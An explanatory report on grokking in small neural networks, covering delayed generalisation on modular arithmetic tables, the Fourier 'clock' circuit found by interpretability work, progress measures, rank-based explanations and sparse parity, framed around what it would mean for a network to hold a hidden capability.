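# Grokking: how late generalisation happens in training, and whether it reveals hidden capabilities

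## What grokking is, and what a hidden capability would be

In grokking, a neural network first fits its training examples perfectly but fails on examples it has not seen. After a long stretch of further training in which nothing seems to improve, it starts to answer the unseen examples correctly too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported the pattern from experiments at OpenAI and named it after a verb in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* that means to understand something completely. Other researchers have since found it with other data and kinds of network, but they disagree about its cause. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, describe several proposed explanations, some of which have evidence against them, and think that more than one mechanism may be involved.

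If a network fails on new examples for a hundred thousand steps and later gets them all right, it may have had the ability for some of that time without ordinary testing detecting it. Ordinary testing might also miss abilities in much larger models. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability that a language model already has, whereas teaching the model a new one takes more information. Whether grokking is evidence of such hidden abilities depends on what was in the network before its score on new examples rose, and on what it means for a network to have an ability.

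### The division run

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, an algorithm called the optimiser runs the network on some examples, computes the loss (a number that is larger the worse the outputs are) and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, written η, sets the size of these moves. To test whether the network has learned anything beyond the examples themselves, experimenters train it on one part of the data, the training set, and use the rest only for measurement. This second part is the validation set, which many authors call the test set. Accuracy is the share of examples the network answers correctly. A network with high training accuracy and poor validation accuracy has overfitted, and practitioners do not normally expect longer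 training to help much.

Power and colleagues used tables of binary operations as their data. A binary operation, such as addition, combines two things to give a third, and its results can be written in a square table with a row for each first member and a column for each second. Most of their tables used the numbers from 0 to 96 with arithmetic modulo 97, where counting returns to 0 after 96, like the hours on a clock. Division in this arithmetic always gives a whole number. One divided by two is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which is 1 modulo 97. Division by zero is excluded, so the division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells. Training a network on half of them and asking it for the rest is, as Power and colleagues note, much like giving it a Sudoku puzzle.

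The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, without its digits, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 follows 11, or that the symbols stood for numbers. It could fill in the empty cells correctly only by using regularities among the filled ones. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the multiplication table without its zeros is an addition table modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. A network given only arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish the two. The same holds for division and subtraction, and in the experiments these two operations did need about the same amount of data.

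Power and colleagues used a small transformer, the architecture also used in today's language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. Given the symbols for "x divided by y equals", it produces a raw score, or logit, for every possible answer and gives the answer with the highest logit. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The cross-entropy loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A network that spread its probability evenly over 97 answers would have a loss of ln 97, about 4.6, and would be right about one time in a hundred.

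The network has enough weights to store the answers to its fewer than 5,000 training equations one by one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a small example using addition modulo 5. Suppose the training set holds 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A stored list of these three answers fits the training set as well as the rule of addition does, but only the rule gives an answer for an equation outside the set, such as 2 + 4 = 1. The grokking literature calls fitting the training set with a stored list memorisation. When Power and colleagues gave up to 3,000 training equations wrong answers, shuffled in from other equations, their networks still reached 100% training accuracy, which confirmed that they could memorise on a large scale.

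In the division run, which used half the table for training, training accuracy was close to perfect before 1,000 steps. There was very little sign of generalisation until 100,000 steps, and validation accuracy was close to perfect only near 1,000,000. Zhao measures such a delay by dividing the step at which validation accuracy passes some threshold by the step at which training accuracy passes it. This ratio is about a thousand for the division run, but it depends on the threshold, as Zhao warns, and can change when the threshold moves from 95% to 99%.

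Researchers usually describe such a run as memorisation, then a plateau, then generalisation. "Plateau" describes the accuracy better than the loss. In the division run, the validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling. For most of the wait, then, the network was getting worse on the unseen equations by the measure used in training, while its accuracy on them stayed flat.

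### Data and weight decay

Power and colleagues found that the long delay was typical when the training set was close to the smallest that let the network generalise within the steps allowed. When the network trained on more of the table, training and validation accuracy rose closer together.

They measured the effect of data size on a different table, that of the group S5. Its members are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and the operation is to perform one rearrangement after another. When the training set held around 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. If that compounds, five such cuts in a row multiply the time by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the set shrank, since there was less to fit. Less data therefore widened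 the gap between fitting the training set and generalising. Within this range, validation accuracy still reached 100% given enough steps, although having less data commonly lowers the final score.

On some tables, the network never generalised within the step limit. One was the table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where it failed even with 95% of the cells in the training set. Power and colleagues concluded that it had only memorised those cells.

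They then compared ways of changing the training procedure, again on S5 and with a limit of 100,000 steps. The most effective was weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With λ for its strength, one step of training becomes

θ ← (1 − ηλ) θ − η u,

where θ is a weight and u is the change that the optimiser derives from the loss. In most of the runs η was 0.001 and λ was 1, so each step took a thousandth off every weight. A weight that the loss did nothing to maintain would lose almost two thirds of its size in 1,000 steps. Weight decay thus holds down the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, which serves as a measure of the network's overall size. It more than halved the amount of data needed for generalisation compared with most of the other changes. Adding random noise to training helped too, by less. So did a variant that pulled the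 weights back towards their starting values instead of towards zero, and from this Power and colleagues inferred that a preference for small weights explains part of the benefit but not all of it. The learning rate had to lie within a window of about a factor of ten for generalisation to happen.

Weight decay brings generalisation forward, but a network can generalise without it. The best-known run, on division, used no weight decay, which is evidence against the simple view that weight decay causes grokking by slowly wearing away the memorised answers. Power and colleagues note in their appendix that they switched it off, and raised the limit to a million steps, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Something else must have kept changing the division network's weights in a useful way after it had fitted its training set. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe one candidate, the slingshot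 mechanism, in which the weights of the last layer repeatedly grow until training becomes unstable, the loss spikes and the network lands in a different region of possible weights. Validation accuracy often improves around these episodes, which disappear when weight decay is on.

Power and colleagues took a first look inside the networks. They plotted the output weights of some networks that had generalised, and for modular addition the numbers lay in an order that reflected the circular arithmetic. They also trained many networks on S5 for a fixed number of steps, by which point about half had high validation accuracy. The successful networks tended to sit in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do less harm (the rank correlation between sharpness and accuracy was −0.80). Both findings describe networks by how they turned out, so they don't show what was inside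 a single network during the plateau, before its validation accuracy rose.

### Four meanings of a hidden capability

Linguists and psychologists have long separated what a person knows from what the person does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies this distinction, which goes back to Noam Chomsky's 1965 work, to language models. Competence is the internal knowledge behind a capacity, and performance is the observable behaviour. Performance can overstate or understate competence, since a student may do well in an exam by cheating, or know the material but panic and do badly. According to the paper, researchers on language models have mostly guarded only against crediting a model with too much competence. A hidden capability would be competence that doesn't show in a model's performance, and missing it would be the opposite error.

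Competence in a machine needs a definition that does not depend on human knowledge. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", and they discuss at length what trying could mean for something that may not be an agent. They treat a model's internal workings, as well as its answers, as possible evidence about its capabilities. They also identify a model with its architecture and particular weights, and treat the prompt's wording and the method of choosing an answer from the output probabilities as conditions of the test. By this definition, the division network at step 50,000 is strictly a different model from the one at step 1,000,000, because their weights differ. The later model's success does not establish that the earlier one had the ability, so anyone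 who claims it did needs evidence from the earlier weights.

"Hidden capability" can mean at least four things. The classification below is this report's own, and its labels are not standard in the literature.

A *masked ability* is a working general mechanism that is already in the weights but that other components override in the output. In the arithmetic case, one part of the network would compute the right quotient for an unseen pair, but another part, left over from memorisation, would give a wrong answer a higher score. The test is ablation, which means removing a component to see what the output depended on. If validation accuracy jumps when the suspected memorising part is deleted, with no further training, the ability was masked. The experiment with wrong answers makes it at least plausible that the same weights can hold both stored answers and a general rule. With up to 1,000 wrong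 answers in the training data, the networks fitted every one and still generalised to the rest of the table nearly as well as before. But this result only describes the networks' behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the rule was also active, and overridden, on the cells with wrong answers.

A *partial ability*, by contrast, is a mechanism that is still forming and would not yet work alone, whatever else was removed from the network. Detecting one requires a progress measure, a quantity read from inside the network that changes gradually before the validation score does. To be convincing, the quantity has to be part of the mechanism that later solves the task. Many quantities, including the weight norm, drift during a long training run, so picking one afterwards because it rose at the right time proves little. Zhao adds that the measure should not be another form of the score it is meant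 to explain. Even a good progress measure supports only a limited claim, since a half-formed mechanism may give no usable answers.

An *unelicited ability* already works, but only under a different prompt or after an intervention on the network's internal state. Researchers can try many prompts on a language model, but the division network accepts only one form of question, so they can only intervene on its internal state. A common intervention, steering, adds a chosen direction to the numbers that pass between layers to test whether the behaviour appears. Zhao cautions that this kind of intervention can bypass the computation that would normally produce those numbers. A sufficiently elaborate intervention could even supply the answer itself, in which case the result would not show that the network had the ability. Prompts raise the same difficulty. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing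 Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, observe that a language model gives practically any text a probability above zero, so it could in principle produce nearly any text. They ask instead what a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training, so the answer depends on the budget. A claim about an unelicited ability should therefore state how much help the network got.

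The remaining possibility is an *ability not yet learned*. Nothing in the present weights performs the task, and further training would create the ability. This is barely a hidden capability, but from outside it looks the same as the others. The test is to train further, but it is weak because a masked or partial ability would also end in success after more training. Success therefore supports this reading only when ablation, progress measures and interventions on the earlier weights have found no such ability. There is also no natural point at which to stop training. At step 50,000, the division network and a network on the x³ + xy² + y table would both have shown perfect fitting and almost no generalisation. The division network later generalised, but the other had still not done so by step 100,000, and those runs can't establish whether more steps would have helped.

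One might hope that the *amount* of further training would separate an ability that was merely waiting from one that had to be built. Donoway and colleagues develop this idea for the fine-tuning of language models, that is, for additional training on a specific task. They start from the observation that a latent and an absent ability can give identical results before fine-tuning. Their measure, the excess description length, is

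EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

The sum adds up the loss on each of the n training examples, measured just before the model first trains on it. Subtracting the loss that the final model, with weights θ*, would have on n fresh examples gives an estimate of how much generally useful information the model absorbed from the data. If the model already has an ability, a few examples may be enough to single it out, and performance improves after very little data. A new ability with many parts typically improves only once the data have covered most of them.

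Grokking fits this scheme badly. All the examples are available from the start, and the network trains on them thousands of times. The sum in the formula is fixed after the first pass, so the measure can then change only with the test loss. It would stay low or even negative through the plateau and rise when the validation loss fell. It would therefore show when the network generalised, which the validation curve already shows, but not what was in the weights beforehand.

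### Why accuracy alone cannot decide

Accuracy is a threshold measure. A prediction counts as right only if the correct answer has the highest logit, however small the gap. Zhao gives an example of how much progress this can hide. Suppose that on every validation example the probability of the right answer climbs from 0.01 to 0.45, while some wrong answer stays slightly ahead and ends at, say, 0.46. Accuracy stays at zero, but the cross-entropy loss drops from 4.6 to 0.8. With 97 possible answers, a probability of 0.01 is about chance level, so the network has gone from chance to nearly choosing the right answer. The two leading logits now differ by about 0.02, and a slight further shift on all examples at once would send accuracy from 0 to 100%, which would look like a sudden discovery on a graph of accuracy.

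Accuracy is zero throughout the flat stretch of that graph, but any of the four kinds of ability could lie behind it. A complete mechanism for division could be contributing strongly to the right answer while memorised material contributes slightly more to the wrong one. The ability would then be masked, and ablating the memorised material would release it. The mechanism could instead be half built, in which case removing its competitors would leave a network that is right only some of the time. The network could also have found a shortcut that narrows the answer to two candidates without settling between them, which would produce probabilities near one half with no mechanism for division in the weights. An unelicited ability need not change the probabilities under the ordinary input, so it is as compatible with the 0.01 as with the 0.45.

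The obvious first remedy is to look at probabilities instead of accuracy. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that, if language models have a competence distinct from their performance, it lies in the probabilities they assign to text, while their performance is what they answer when prompted. Zhao's example gives this some support, since the network would be right 45% of the time if one drew answers at random according to its probabilities instead of always taking the top one. But probabilities are still outputs, so although they can rule out that a network has learned nothing relevant to the answer, they do not separate a masked mechanism from a partial one or from a shortcut. They also need to be compared with chance, because even a network that guesses blindly among 97 answers will eventually produce the right one if one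 draws often enough.

Language models sometimes gain abilities abruptly as they grow, and researchers dispute how many of these jumps are products of the scoring threshold. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps may result from all-or-nothing scoring, since smoother measures improved steadily over the same range. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this claim by scoring models at intermediate stages of training on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. The turning point in performance remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct choice, or with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, so although a threshold can produce a jump, it doesn't explain all of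 them.

The division run does not fit the threshold explanation neatly either. If the right answers had been gaining probability gradually and evenly, as in Zhao's example, the validation loss would have fallen during the plateau, but it rose until about step 100,000. Something useful may still have been forming. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a network without weight decay can keep enlarging its logits, so growing confidence in wrong answers could have outweighed a modest gain elsewhere. Accuracy and loss are both computed from outputs, so they cannot distinguish between these possibilities. That requires examining the network's internals to find the parts that do the arithmetic.

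## Modular addition: the network that was taken apart

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined a small transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. They first worked out the algorithm in the finished network's weights, then measured how much of it was present at each earlier stage of training. This approach is called mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the computations inside it.

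The addition table modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells. The network, a single-layer transformer, trained on 30% of them, about 3,800, leaving about 8,900 for testing. It first turns each number's symbol into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. Four attention heads then carry information from the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, where the network gives its answer. A block of 512 simple units, or neurons, transforms the result, and a final set of weights converts their outputs into the 113 logits.

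Nanda and colleagues trained the network for 40,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here is a single step because every step used the whole set. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

### Adding by turning round a circle

On a clock face, adding three hours means turning the hand by a quarter of a circle. The network does something similar, but on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, each number is k/113 of a turn past the one before it, so the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. After 113 steps the hand has made k full turns and is back at the start, so the circle suits arithmetic modulo 113. The main network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call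 its key frequencies. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, used other sets of three or four frequencies.

The embedding supplies each number's position on each circle as a pair of coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second. The attention heads and the neurons combine these into the coordinates of the sum, by two identities from school trigonometry:

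cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Both require multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information it carries by a weight that itself depends on the input, and in this network those weights rise and fall as waves in a and b. The last set of weights then compares the position of the sum with the position of every possible answer c, by a third identity:

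cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This cosine equals 1 when c is at the same point on the circle as a + b, and is smaller otherwise. The logit of c is a weighted sum of five such cosines, one for each key frequency.

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. On the circle with k = 14, the number 50 is at 22/113 of a turn and 80 is at 103/113. Together they make 125/113, which is one full turn plus 12/113, the position of 17. So 17 scores 1 on this circle, but its immediate neighbours, 9 and 25, score 0.998, which is too close for a reliable decision. The circle with k = 35 separates them from 17, because both score −0.99 there. With equal weights on all five circles, 17 scores 5, while 18 scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −1.97. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, at about 2.59 each. These scores depend only on how far c is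 from the right answer, so the margin is the same for every sum in the table, whether or not the network has trained on it.

### Evidence that the network works this way

A network can contain information without using it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a wave of research between 2016 and 2019 that catalogued the information in networks' internal activity, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence. Nanda and colleagues faced the same problem, since finding sines and cosines in a network doesn't show that its answers depend on them.

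Nanda and colleagues first checked how well the formulas fit, using the share of variance explained, which is 100% when a formula reproduces all the variation in a quantity. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies available had a sizeable presence in the embedding, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of those. The researchers read the neurons' outputs along the ten directions that matter for the logits, a cosine and a sine for each of these five key frequencies. Along those directions, the formulas for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. The weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, an expression in the sines and cosines of just one frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

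Ablation gave stronger evidence, because it showed that the finished network both contains the Fourier algorithm and depends on it. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the deleted parts had been slightly raising the loss. Restricting the neurons' outputs to the ten directions halved the loss. Removing only those ten directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing blindly among 113 answers. The other four networks behaved in the same way.

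### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues had identified the circuit, they could look for it in the network at earlier epochs. They turned their ablations into two progress measures, borrowing the idea of progress measures from earlier work on a different task.

The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain. It is calculated by writing the logits for the whole table of pairs as a sum of waves in a and b, keeping only a constant and the waves that belong to the circuit, and computing the loss from those. A falling restricted loss means the circuit's part of the output is getting better.

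The *excluded loss* is measured the opposite way, by deleting the key frequencies, keeping everything else, and computing the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers should spread over all frequencies, so deleting five would hardly affect them, but answers from the circuit would fail. A rising excluded loss therefore means that the network has come to rely on the circuit even for pairs it had once memorised.

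They use these measures to divide the main run into three phases. The first, *memorisation*, lasts until epoch 1,400. The training loss and the excluded loss fall together, so the network is fitting its training pairs without relying on the key frequencies. The restricted loss stays high.

*Circuit formation* runs from epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400. Training and test loss stay flat while the network changes internally. The excluded loss rises, the restricted loss starts to fall, and the sum of the squared weights shrinks.

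During *cleanup*, from epoch 9,400 to epoch 14,000, the excluded loss levels off while the restricted loss keeps falling. The squared weights and the test loss now drop sharply.

The circuit forms in the second phase, but the test score doesn't jump until the last because memorised material still interferes on unseen pairs. Each logit is the sum of a contribution from the circuit and one from the memorised material. On a training pair, both raise the right answer's score. On an unseen pair, the circuit still does, but the memorised material adds scores unrelated to the correct sum, and the network answers wrongly as long as these are larger than the circuit's margin. Once the circuit handles the training pairs, the network no longer needs the memorised answers to keep the loss low. They also take more weight to store, so weight decay removes them. The circuit's margin is nearly the same for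 every sum, so the interference drops below it for most unseen pairs at about the same time, and accuracy rises sharply.

Two further results support this account. Without weight decay, the network never generalised and the excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that no circuit formed. Power and colleagues' division network did generalise without weight decay, but only after far more steps than Nanda and colleagues allowed. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also worked in place of weight decay, so having some pressure against stored answers seems to matter more than using weight decay specifically.

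The order of the phases is better established than their timing. The epoch boundaries come from one run. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they reached the later phases at different times. Single runs of very small transformers can also be fragile: Ootani (2026) reports in *Small Enough to Know Everything* that changing only how the computer handles floating-point arithmetic changed whether a run generalised in 16–19% of cases, although the overall success rate stayed about the same.

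### Was the ability masked or only partial?

At epoch 9,000, shortly before the jump, the main network's ability was masked if the circuit alone would already have answered unseen sums correctly, and partial if the circuit would still have got many wrong.

Nanda and colleagues favour the first reading. In an appendix, they plot the network's accuracy with only the key frequencies kept. This filtering improves accuracy during training, and they conclude that the network learns to generalise before it removes the noise. They show the result as a curve, without stating its values. The filter is also a problem because it operates on the whole table at once, so the filtered logits for one pair depend on those of all the others, including the training pairs.

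High accuracy after filtering is not enough to establish that the circuit was complete. Suppose a network only stored a list, with a score of 20 for the right answer on each training pair and zero for everything else. It would have no information about unseen sums. But about 30% of the pairs that add up to any given number are in the training set, and the filter would spread their right answers over the rest. The right answer would then nearly always come first on unseen pairs as well. It would lead by only about a quarter of a point, and the loss would be about 4.2, not far below that of a blind guess.

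The restricted loss is much less prone to this error, but it can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the circuit is complete but weak, so that each of the five cosines has a weight of only one half. The right answer then scores 2.5 and the next-best answers about 1.3, so the circuit gets every sum right. But the softmax gives the right answer a probability of only about 8%, for a loss of about 2.5. A middling restricted loss can therefore come from either a complete but weak circuit or a half-finished one.

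Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, provide figures for both measures. They trained the same kind of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, again with 30% of the pairs and a weight decay of 1, and followed 29 runs that generalised. They define the onset of grokking as the first step at which test accuracy reaches 95%. They also filter each pair's logits separately, so no answers leak from one pair to another, but they compute both losses on the training pairs. The averages over the 29 runs were:

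| Test accuracy | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15.7% | 2.09 | 4.8 |
| 26.2% | 1.37 | 8.1 |
| 57.7% | 0.64 | 14.7 |
| 82.4% | 0.26 | 16.6 |
| 96.9% | 0.12 | 16.2 |
| 100.0% | 0.12 | 18.4 |

The first row describes the networks 3,000 steps before the onset. They had fitted their training pairs within the first 250 steps, but by this point removing the key frequencies raised their loss on those pairs to 4.8, slightly worse than guessing at random among 97 answers (4.6), so what remained of the memorised solution could no longer fit the training set by itself. The key frequencies alone gave a loss of 2.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 12% for the right answer, well above chance. Some of that may come from memorised answers, which also contain a little of every frequency.

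The circuit grew before the network lost the memorised material. The restricted loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before the onset, and the excluded loss had risen halfway about 1,000 steps before it. But test accuracy was rising throughout this period, so the network did not have a strong circuit and zero test accuracy for long.

The evidence for a partial ability is good, because for thousands of steps before the jump the network contained a growing part of the mechanism that later solved the task. It probably also had a masked ability during the last part of the wait, since the circuit developed ahead of the cleanup, but these tests don't establish when the circuit first became good enough to answer unseen sums on its own. Finding out would require filtering each unseen pair separately at every stage of training and counting the right answers.

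### Does it matter that the frequencies come from the finished network?

Nanda and colleagues identified the frequencies to keep in the main run (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) from the network at the end of training. Nobody could have known them at epoch 5,000. One may therefore object that the restricted loss describes what the network was going to become, and that using it to judge the earlier network attributes to that network something it had not yet learned.

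Choosing the frequencies in hindsight helps the experimenter only a little. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, so naming the right five takes 22 bits of information. The answer to a single sum takes nearly seven bits, so the choice could convey the answers to about three sums and cannot explain good performance on thousands. The filter also assumes that outputs should follow waves in a and b, and this assumption helps much more, as the stored list showed.

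Nanda and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't use the final frequencies. It computes the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest value. They report that the curves look broadly similar. This version still assumes that the network will use circles, an idea that came from studying finished networks, but it doesn't depend on how a particular run turned out.

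The objection is stronger against prediction. Researchers can legitimately use later knowledge of the circuit to check whether part of it was present at epoch 5,000, because the measurement still uses the weights from that epoch. But they can't legitimately use that knowledge to forecast at epoch 5,000 that the network will generalise. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

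Mehendale and Chopra tested a measure of how close a network's weights are to single pure waves. Computing it requires neither test data nor knowledge of the final frequencies. The measure rose before generalisation began in nearly every transformer that generalised, but it also rose in all seven transformers that had not generalised after 25,000 steps. Six of those had weaker weight decay, so they might have needed more time. It also rose in all five simpler networks that learned tables with shuffled answers, where there was no rule to find. Periodic weights alone are therefore poor evidence that a network will generalise.

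Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of successive numbers. In their theory, weight decay pushes the embeddings towards even spacing, and Fourier measures work because they indirectly pick up some of this evenness. Their measure needs no list of frequencies. They recommend it because it tracks the test loss almost exactly, but that makes it less useful for finding progress that the test loss misses. They also argue that even spacing is not enough for grokking, since the choice of training pairs limits how many unseen sums the network can get right.

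### Another algorithm for the same task

Nanda and colleagues also analysed networks with other sizes, numbers of layers and moduli, and concluded that all those that had generalised under weight decay used some variant of the Fourier algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can differ more than this suggests. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant value. The typical network with ordinary attention used the algorithm described above, which they call the Clock, while the typical network with constant attention used a different one, the Pizza.

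The Pizza also begins by placing both numbers on a circle. Instead of adding their angles, it takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by determining which line the midpoint lies nearest to, rather as one might ask which slice of a pizza an olive is on. This needs no multiplication of the two inputs, only an operation like taking an absolute value, which ordinary neurons do easily. The logit of answer c from one circle is

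|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's formula. The first factor depends on the *difference* between the two numbers, and it is close to zero when they lie almost opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet, so the network can hardly distinguish one slice from another.

Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a Pizza network and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%, even though it describes the wrong algorithm. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the Clock formula explained 95%, and their analysis of the attention heads separately supports the Clock. But in another of their networks, which trained on 80% of the table and got almost every sum right, the Clock formula explained only 64%,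 so that network could be using another algorithm.

Both algorithms produce waves at a few frequencies, so a falling restricted loss does not distinguish between them. Removing circles from a Pizza network also shows what a partial ability can look like. The network got 32.8% of all sums right with only its strongest circle, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because each circle compensated for the others' errors, while a Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

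In the embedding of the Pizza networks, Zhong and colleagues found three clearly visible circles besides the three that produced most of the accuracy. The main three alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the other three alone gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the weaker circles formed early to compensate for the stronger ones, and that weight decay later removed them from the computation. If so, structure visible in the weights can be a remnant of an earlier stage of training as well as the start of something new.

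### Does simplification cause the jump?

If cleanup makes the test score rise, one might expect that simplifying the network sooner would make it generalise sooner. Several researchers have suggested that a pressure towards simpler weights causes grokking. One measure of simplicity is effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a table of weights acts. It comes from the table's singular values, which give the strength of each direction. If σ̂ᵢ is the share of the i-th singular value in their total, then

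effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ σ̂ᵢ ln σ̂ᵢ).

A table's effective rank is 10 if it has ten equally strong directions and near 1 if a single direction dominates. The Fourier circuit needs only a cosine and a sine for each frequency, so a network that uses only this circuit should have a table with a low effective rank.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the sudden drop in validation loss coincides with the onset of low rank. Mehendale and Chopra examined which drives which in 29 transformers, where grokking began between step 6,500 and step 21,000. The effective rank of the weights leading into the neurons fell most steeply about 900 steps after the onset of grokking on average, however early or late the onset was. The fall began before the onset, but in 28 of the 29 runs test accuracy had already passed 10% by then. Transformers that memorised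 without generalising lost 15–23% of their effective rank after step 4,000, compared with about 60% for those that generalised.

The order of events suggests that low rank isn't the cause of grokking, and Mehendale and Chopra tested this by imposing low rank from the start. They wrote a table of weights as the product of two narrower tables, which caps its rank. Because the product form itself changes the speed of training, they compared the capped networks with others that had the same form but no effective cap. The finished networks needed only about 13 directions in the weights leading into the neurons. A cap of 32 on these weights barely changed the average onset of grokking, which was 14,350 steps with the cap and 14,100 without it. Caps of 24 and 16 delayed the onset and made some runs fail. Capping the embedding did more harm, with 15 of 20 runs never generalising. Mehendale and Chopra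 conclude that the loss of rank is a signature of grokking and does not drive it.

Mehendale and Chopra did only five runs for each cap, and the runs differed widely, so they could have missed a small effect in either direction. A cap from the first step also limits how many directions a network may use while the circuit is still forming, whereas cleanup removes memorised material once the circuit can replace it. The result therefore counts against the idea that low rank itself brings generalisation forward, but it does not contradict Nanda and colleagues' account of the jump. Another of Mehendale and Chopra's measurements fits that account. They counted how many directions they had to keep for the outputs to stay within 10% of their original values. In most of the tables of weights they examined, this count had completed half of its fall between 740 and 960 steps before the onset, at about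 the time the excluded loss rose.

Cleanup does not seem to happen in every case, though. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a simpler network without attention on addition modulo 97, using a squared-error loss. It generalised at about step 12,700 with no weight decay, and at almost the same step with a little. Its outputs depended on nearly all of its 128 directions both before it generalised and long after.

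## Sparse parity: progress under a flat score, and attempts to predict the jump

In the addition network, memorised answers kept the test score from showing some of the progress. A score can also stay flat in a network that has memorised nothing. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied such a case and introduced the idea of a progress measure.

The task is sparse parity. The network receives a string of n random bits and has to output whether the number of ones at k particular positions is odd or even. It gets no information about which positions count, and the other n − k bits are irrelevant.

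Suppose the string has six bits and only positions 2, 3 and 5 count. In the string 101100, those bits are 0, 1 and 0, so the answer is "odd". Someone who knows that positions 2 and 3 count, but not position 5, sees one 1. The answer is "odd" if the fifth bit is 0 and "even" if it is 1, and both are equally likely. The same is true for every string, so knowing two of the three positions gives 50% accuracy, the same as knowing none. Of the 20 ways to choose three positions out of six, 19 give 50% accuracy and one gives 100%. Accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a guess is getting closer to the right three positions.

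### How the relevant weights grow

With n = 50 bits and k = 3 relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible sets. Each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 15 or so examples nearly contain enough information to identify the right set. The hard part is the computation. Barak and colleagues cite a known result that, with slightly noisy gradients, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k.

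They trained fifteen network designs on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four relevant positions, using between 1 and 1,024 new examples per step. For every combination, at least five of 25 random starts reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the learning rates they tried. In most designs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly.

Two results suggest that such a curve does not come from blind search, in which the weights wander until they happen to hit the solution. Blind search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs finished in much less than the typical time. Very wide networks would amount to many searches in parallel, but they were not proportionally faster.

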